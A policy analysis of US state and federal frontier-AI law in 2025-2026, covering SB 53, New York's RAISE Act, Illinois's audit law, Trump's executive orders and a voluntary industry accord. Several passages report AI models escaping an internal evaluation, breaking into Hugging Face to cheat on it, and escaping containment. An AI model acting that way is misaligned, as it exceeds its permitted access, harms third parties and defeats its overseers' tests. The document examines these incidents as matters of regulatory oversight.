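The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to the group, OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that only a model that could also operate autonomously for long periods needed these safeguards. It said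 it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 but conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

This dispute shows a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. OpenAI wrote the text it was accused of violating, and the vaguer a framework is, the harder it is to prove a breach. Still, before 2026 OpenAI would have been accused only of breaking a promise. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but that statement did not oblige it to investigate this case.

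The public can't easily tell what else has happened under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to begin producing anonymous annual summaries until January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due then too.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a server to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

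At least two kinds of conduct on SB 53's list seem to have occurred: an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But the attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage, so most of the incident definition doesn't apply. The deception clause might apply, but only if exploiting a flaw counts as deceiving OpenAI and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, loss of control that caused financial damage would have been enough, and Hugging Face's costs from the break-in might have qualified. The September 2025 amendments may therefore be the reason there is no clear duty to report the episode.

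On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. The proposal would extend the law to harm well below the catastrophic threshold, at least for monitoring.

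*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, which may overstate how much the company's position changed. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill would have been SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter urging him to avoid state requirements that duplicated or conflicted with federal and allied safety frameworks, but Diario TI points out that the letter did not name SB 53.

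### Did the framing survive by giving up its remedies?

Critics of SB 53 say that its supporters saved the idea of catastrophic risk by giving up most of the measures that would have reduced that risk. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes a law weakened after industry lobbying. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described to Nolan "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company adopts a safety plan of its choice and only has to be honest about it. The criticism is hard to deny when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047. SB 53 doesn't let California stop the release of a dangerous model, require a developer to be able to shut one down, or send in an auditor. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the penalty clause covers.

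Wiener answered that the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success". The legislature also found that voluntary reporting had been too inconsistent to protect the public. Anthropic warned that competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and argued that a law would hold all of them to the same requirement. Anthropic's argument is a convincing defence of disclosure but a weaker defence of safety standards, because a company under competitive pressure can still lower its own standard if it publishes the change and a justification.

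The supporters' case looks better when SB 53 is compared with earlier federal policy. Biden's order made companies report test results to the Commerce Department, but it didn't make them publish a safety plan or follow one, and the permanent reporting rule never took effect. SB 53's duties are in a state statute that no president can revoke. California also lost no existing protection when SB 1047 failed, because the bill's remedies had never been law.

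The September amendments are harder to defend in this way. The committee had unanimously approved the stronger text, and nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed it. The amendments also narrowed the definition itself, most importantly by removing attacks in which a model assists a human hacker. Such attacks are a common-sense example of catastrophic misuse, and Biden's definition could have covered them because it didn't depend on whether a person was supervising the attack.

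## New York, Illinois and the attempts to override state law

California's definition of catastrophic risk became law in New York and Illinois within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53. During the same period, President Trump and his allies in Congress tried several times to override state AI laws. By October 2026, none of these attempts had displaced a state law on frontier models.

### Three versions of the RAISE Act

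New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes the act as inspired by SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Like SB 1047, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It imposed duties on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

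The bill also covered some cheaper models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a small one with similar abilities. It covered a small model only if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The version first introduced in the New York State Senate had no such minimum.

"Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It could result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer would share the blame for harm that someone else inflicted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented the harm.

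The bill required developers to test for evasion of human control, though it did not count evasion as a critical harm in itself. Developers also had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a "safety incident", but only if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The bill's strictest clause prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill did not require an outside audit.

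Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with an agreement to replace its text. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, she signed the June bill unamended and set out the changes she had negotiated in a separate memorandum. In the memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

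Legislators introduced the replacement in January, a day before their 2026 session began (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The December text was to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so that stricter version may have been in force for about a week.

The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as S. 8828, repeals the earlier article in full and replaces it with a new one, much of which comes from California's law.

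| Subject | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the harm | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" | Same as the amendment |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | Same as the amendment |
| Evading control | A subject for testing | A listed form of catastrophic risk | Same as the amendment |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amendment |
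| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Same as the amendment |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

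The 72-hour deadline is the main provision New York kept from its own bill. New York added the office in the Department of Financial Services, and this office is stronger than its Californian counterpart. It can write rules, and large developers must register with it every two years and pay its running costs. That funding gives it some protection from the budget cuts that Patashnik and Zelizer describe as a quiet way to undo a law. However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

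New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the separate rule for distilled models, and a requirement to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also cut the maximum penalty by 90%.

New York's amendments also narrowed the incidents that companies must report, which is a less obvious loss. Under the June 2025 text, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would probably have been a safety incident that OpenAI had to report within 72 hours, since its models did something nobody had asked for and its controls failed. Like SB 53, the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. New York made evading control part of its definition of catastrophic risk but removed the clause most likely to give the state early warning of it.

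### Audits return in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

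Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other American law requires outside audits of large AI developers. Illinois revived the idea less than a year after California legislators dropped it from SB 53, and its audits start two years earlier than California's would have.

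The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, would require the auditor to have no financial interest in the developer and to have access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer would have to provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but could make the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

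The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls the reviews safety audits, which is a little generous. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, which largely means whether it kept its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Still, an audit would help in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could examine OpenAI's internal records, whereas the Midas Project had to argue from public documents that OpenAI had broken its framework.

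The same version of the bill lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires equivalent audits. Developers therefore could not use a weaker federal standard to avoid the audits unless Congress preempted the Illinois law altogether.

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

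Under SB 813, no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. As an incentive, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider that the system was audited under the state's standards, although this doesn't settle the case. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a January analysis, names an organization called Fathom as the bill's source and describes a new state commission to run the scheme. The final law gives that work to an existing agency instead.

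Auditing therefore came back as a duty in Illinois and a voluntary service in California. The California version could still be useful if it helps create the auditing industry that SB 53's original audit requirement was meant to wait for. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Newsom also called for action "from every level of government" (quoted in MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

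The governors who signed the three frontier laws are all Democrats, but Republican legislators did not oppose the laws as a bloc. The RAISE Act's sponsors in the New York Senate included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the laws of California and New York and does not criticise it. A Republican in Utah sponsored an AI safety bill in 2026, which shows some Republican interest in the subject, but he later withdrew it, so it is much weaker evidence than a law.

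### From the moratorium to Executive Order 14365

Congress considered overriding state AI laws before most of these frontier laws existed. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It would have applied to state AI laws in general, so senators could reject it for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as protecting children or defending their states' powers. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what senators thought about frontier models, though it is good evidence that a blanket ban was unpopular.

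Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", of state laws that embed "ideological bias" in models, and of states that regulate beyond their borders. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

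- The Attorney General was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce was also to make states on that list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
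- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

The only state law Trump named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. His order did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk, so it did not dispute the states' account of the danger, but parts of it could still affect their laws on frontier models. The Commerce Department was to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the proposed national standard also concerned disclosure. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act consist mostly of disclosure duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that both "could be prime targets".

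Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning. US Senate Democrats, led by Ed Markey, introduced a bill to block the order.

### What the litigation task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to her staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Bondi or her appointee would lead it, and its members would come from offices including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. It would also consult David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, about which laws to challenge.

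The main court action since then concerns Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the law. The court let it join, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

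It is unclear whether the task force was responsible for the suit. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and does not mention the task force. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work.

The legal argument also differed from those emphasised in the executive order. xAI argued that Colorado was restricting its speech and regulating business in other states, while the Justice Department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase "diversity". Colorado replaced the law three weeks later, only partly because of the federal government.

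The federal government does not appear to have then sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. The administration may have found those laws less objectionable, which would fit its treatment of the civil rights framing elsewhere. But Colorado's law was also easier to challenge, because xAI had already sued and the department had an equal protection argument that would not work against a law on biological weapons and loss of control over models. The department could still challenge SB 53, more likely on free speech or interstate commerce grounds.

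A delay in the Commerce Department's list, which was due by 11 March, would hold up two of the order's other measures. States could lose broadband money only if they were on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline started only when Commerce published it.

### The White House framework of March 2026

Trump's order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its seven sections cover children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, jobs and the preemption of state law.

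The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the framework. "Frontier" appears in only one recommendation, in the section on communities, between one on scams against older people and one on grants for small businesses. The framework recommends there that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that the agencies make plans to mitigate "potential concerns", partly by consulting developers.

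Eight months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had named cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon as dangers and directed CAISI to evaluate models for them. The framework names no particular danger and proposes no tests, reports or duties for companies. It doesn't mention loss of control, and the misuse framing survives only in the idea that the most capable models raise national security questions that the government should be able to answer. But the framework didn't cancel the Action Plan, so it shows what the White House wanted Congress to enact, not everything officials considered dangerous.

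The preemption proposals are much more specific. States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House described as "inherently interstate" with implications for foreign policy and national security. This would probably invalidate most of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, since those laws impose duties on companies because the companies train large models.

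States would also be unable to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In Deborah Stone's terms, this treats misuse as having an intentional cause, with the user alone to blame. The misuse framing in Biden's order and the state laws also makes the developer responsible for guarding the model. The restriction might have little effect on SB 53, which penalizes companies for their own failures, such as a false statement or a broken safety promise. It would apply more clearly to a law that made developers pay for an attack by one of their users.

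The White House also opposed any new federal body to make rules for AI. If Congress had followed the framework exactly, it would have replaced the state laws on catastrophic risk with almost nothing. The framework had no legal force of its own, and preemption was still unresolved in the House bills of 2026.

### Why the state definitions match

The three legislatures that defined catastrophic risk in the same way did not do so fully independently. New York's June 2025 bill is the best evidence of independent agreement, because its drafters finished before SB 53 became law and named some of the same dangers, but they had started from SB 1047, as SB 53's author had. New York also started with almost the same casualty threshold as California's July 2025 bill, and changed it to more than 50 only after California had done so. Nothing suggests that New York officials studied for themselves where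 to set the threshold.

The wording is much more similar than shared concerns would explain. New York and Illinois both repeat details such as "theft by false pretense" in the list of crimes. New York's amendment also appears to contain a copying error. It exempts companies' assessments of internal risks from public disclosure and cites the transparency section as their source, but the duty to send summaries of those assessments to the state is in the reporting section. Illinois's bill puts that duty in the transparency section, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and left the old reference in place.

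Convenience is a good reason for states to copy each other's legal definitions, because a company that operates in all three states can then assess its models once. Morrison Foerster suggested that New York's amendment could make compliance easier for large developers that operate in several states. Matching definitions also weaken Trump's complaint about 50 discordant regimes. Weakening that complaint may have appealed to Hochul in December 2025, although her stated objection was that the bill was too vague.

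New York's legislators conceded little of substance when they changed the label. While the bill still used "critical harm", a New York State Senate press release had already described AI's "catastrophic risks".

Industry pressure is harder to assess. Most of the changes in New York's amendment favored developers. It reduced penalties, removed the ban on dangerous releases and postponed the law until 2027. The legislature also found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", so they had largely accepted the duty it imposed. But this doesn't prove that companies asked for the changes, and records of lobbying and of Hochul's negotiations would be better evidence.

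Companies that wanted uniform rules also got much less than they could have hoped for, because the duties that cost them money differ by state. California sets a 15-day deadline, while New York and Illinois set a 72-hour one. New York also imposes fees and may add new rules, and Illinois requires audits. If industry pressure were the main reason the definitions match, one would expect the duties to match too.

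New York and Illinois therefore most likely copied California's language for legal convenience, and industry pressure probably explains some of what New York left out. The three laws are best counted as one piece of drafting that three states adopted. Adopting it was still a choice, since Illinois legislators departed from California on audits and could have changed the definition too. They may have kept the definition because they agreed with it, or because reopening it would have endangered the bill.

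## The White House returns to frontier risk, April to December 2026

The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 did not name any specific danger from frontier models. In June, Trump signed an order on testing such models before release, and in September he signed a pledge under which companies would monitor their models' "alignment". Neither the order nor the pledge imposes a duty on AI developers, but they bring back parts of the misuse, pre-deployment testing and loss of control framings.

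### Mythos and the cyber alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic first gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences before the model became more widely available, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports.

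Attackers could use the same ability. This concern is the cyber half of the misuse framing, and it closely matches the second example in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. In 2026 officials had to deal with the kind of model that Biden's drafters had expected.

*New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a commentary by lawyers, credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with changing the administration's view of whether government should be involved in frontier AI at all. The timing supports this, since the March framework came just before Mythos and the new testing policy just after.

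The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Tom's Hardware reported that the case was still unresolved in June. Any later restriction on Anthropic's models could therefore reflect the models' danger, the dispute, or both.

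### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let the government evaluate models "before they are publicly available" and again after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Lutnick's June 2025 list of CAISI's tasks hadn't mentioned release, so the essential part of the pre-deployment testing framing was now back in an official text. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

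The stated reason was national security. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said that measurement was essential to "understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". The announcement doesn't contain the word "safety". One benefit it lists for the agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", a phrase taken from Lutnick's 2025 instructions. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, presumably the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, to reflect those instructions and the AI Action Plan.

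The testing resembles what the AI Safety Institute did under Biden, but with more secrecy and more agencies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers want to know what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals. For the same reason, Biden's definition didn't exempt models that had safeguards. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

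Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation its website's description of the three agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Nothing suggests the agreements themselves ended.

### "FDA for AI" and the fight over clearance

Under voluntary testing, a company can still release a model that does badly. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials wanted to go further during the spring and publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs before they go on sale. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made vetting before release mandatory.

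By late May the draft had become voluntary. It ruled out licensing and asked companies for 90 days of early access. The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled after what Lennett describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

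Sacks objected to the people who held the framing, and Trump objected to the possible drawbacks of its remedy. Neither is reported to have denied that a model could help someone attack a hospital or a bank. That may explain why Trump could sign a nearly identical order days later, on 2 June, that cut the access period to at most 30 days.

### A frontier model defined by a secret threshold

The June order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the Federal Register (2026) published three days later. Trump's stated reason is that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". Much of the order is about defending computers. It directs agencies to protect their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry can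 find software flaws and distribute patches.

Under Section 3, officials were to build a classified process for measuring frontier models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and for setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and electronic intelligence service, would decide whether each model reached that level after consulting other officials. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they gave the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

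In 2025, the federal government stopped using the frontier model framing to decide which models its policies covered. It revived the framing in 2026 with a different rule for coverage.

| | Biden's order (2023) | SB 53 (2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the text | Size, general use and dangerous abilities, with 10^26 operations as the default line for reporting | General use and more than 10^26 operations | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
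| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Weapons, cyberattack, other serious crimes, evasion of control | Cyberattack |
| Who can tell whether a model qualifies | The developer, from published criteria | The developer, from published criteria | The director of the NSA |
| What the developer must do | Report training plans and test results | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Nothing |

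The order's test of ability answers one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that a small specialised model may be as dangerous as a large one. A small model that was very good at hacking could qualify as a covered frontier model. But the test covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, so the government hadn't lost interest in biological risks, but the president's main text on frontier models left them out.

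The order never mentions loss of control. AI agents appear in Section 4, where Trump tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In Deborah Stone's terms, the cause is intentional, with a person using the agent as a tool.

Trump also wrote that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. The clause stops officials from using Section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but it doesn't limit any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. Lennett's reading that it forbids an "FDA for AI" is therefore a little too strong.

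The commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation in the voluntary scheme could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, describes the administration as working "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden's approach had consisted of a reporting duty and voluntary tests.

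### Export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the delay of GPT-5.6

By the summer, the administration had gone further than its own order. It had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer, which reports both decisions, attributes the export controls to "a war of influence" among people close to the president and quotes no official finding about the models.

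The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. CAISI, an office in the same department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access, while an official at the National Economic Council argued for terms closer to Sacks's views.

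Without a stated reason, the framing can only be inferred from the legal instrument. An export control treats a model as a dual-use good and foreign access to it as the danger. This is a narrower version of the misuse framing, because the control does nothing to stop an American from using the same model for an attack. It also doesn't address whether the model itself is reliable. The supply chain dispute raises the possibility that officials were partly acting against a company they disliked.

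The framing behind the delay of GPT-5.6 is even less certain. If security officials wanted time to repair flaws that the model could exploit, the reason was cyber misuse, as in the June order. The procedure is clearer. OpenAI had the model ready, and the administration delayed it and later approved it. This looks very much like clearance before release, although the president had just written that his order did not authorize this. The administration published no criteria for the decision, so neither OpenAI nor the public could check it against a standard.

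### The Hugging Face incident and the unpublished framework

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which AI agents had got into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, citing Reuters.

These incidents didn't fit the framing that the White House had adopted in June. The cyberattack on Hugging Face resulted from a loss of control. Nobody had asked the models to attack, no foreign buyer was involved, and the only people taking part were the developer's own staff, who were running a test. Section 4 of the June order, which covers prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, offers little help when nobody intended the break-in.

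The administration's next step still focused on models' hacking ability. On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework for testing new models was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, CBS News reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that this came weeks after the agents' attacks. Trump's June order had set a deadline of 1 August, so the attacks didn't determine the date.

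The White House declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the drafters added anything about models that act without instructions, a subject the order didn't require them to address.

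### What six companies promised on 29 September

By late September, the pressure had grown. OpenAI had paused training its most powerful models after one of them escaped containment, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports a recent poll in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models.

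On 29 September Trump held a lunch for technology executives and released a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, under which each company will:

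- monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
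- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The three areas in the first commitment are the same ones Lutnick gave CAISI as examples in June 2025. The rest of the sentence goes beyond his list. "Alignment" is the safety researchers' term for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and a model that accesses systems in unintended ways is, in the ordinary sense, out of its developer's control. The signatories also agreed that a company must ensure its technology "behaves as intended", and openly used the words "safely" and "safety".

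The clause on hacking describes the Hugging Face incident better than Biden's definition does, since his example of lost control required deception or obfuscation. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers incidents below the state laws' thresholds. In March the White House had wanted to shield developers from penalties for crimes that other people commit with their models, but the Accord makes developers responsible for harm when no one else is to blame.

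Loss of control is now a stated federal concern, but nobody in government has the job of acting on it. It was previously confined to speeches, but it now appears in the Accord, which the president signed and the White House published. The commitments in the Accord are the companies' own. It doesn't require any federal agency to test for loss of control, collect reports of it or respond when it happens, and neither the CAISI announcement in May nor the order in June mentions loss of control.

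The Accord is also a weak promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings, as TechSpot points out. The Accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves standards to future meetings among the companies. Illinois's law is much stricter on each of these points, but its audits don't begin until 2028.

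The closest precedent is the companies' July 2023 pledge to Biden, which covered testing before release and listed bias among the risks. The companies in Trump's Accord promise audited controls during training and deployment, and don't mention bias. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI made both pledges. Microsoft made the first, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch for the Accord and didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times. The 2023 pledge soon led to an executive order with a reporting duty. The Accord's signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually.

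### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. According to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026), Trump had already complained to the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and the State Department had told diplomats to switch terms.

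Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and many arguments about loss of control start from such a system. Trump brought the term into federal policy without the danger that researchers associate with it. Under his definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so an ordinary program for scoring loan applications could count.

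The official reason for the change was to reflect the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This wording promotes AI and does not describe a problem.

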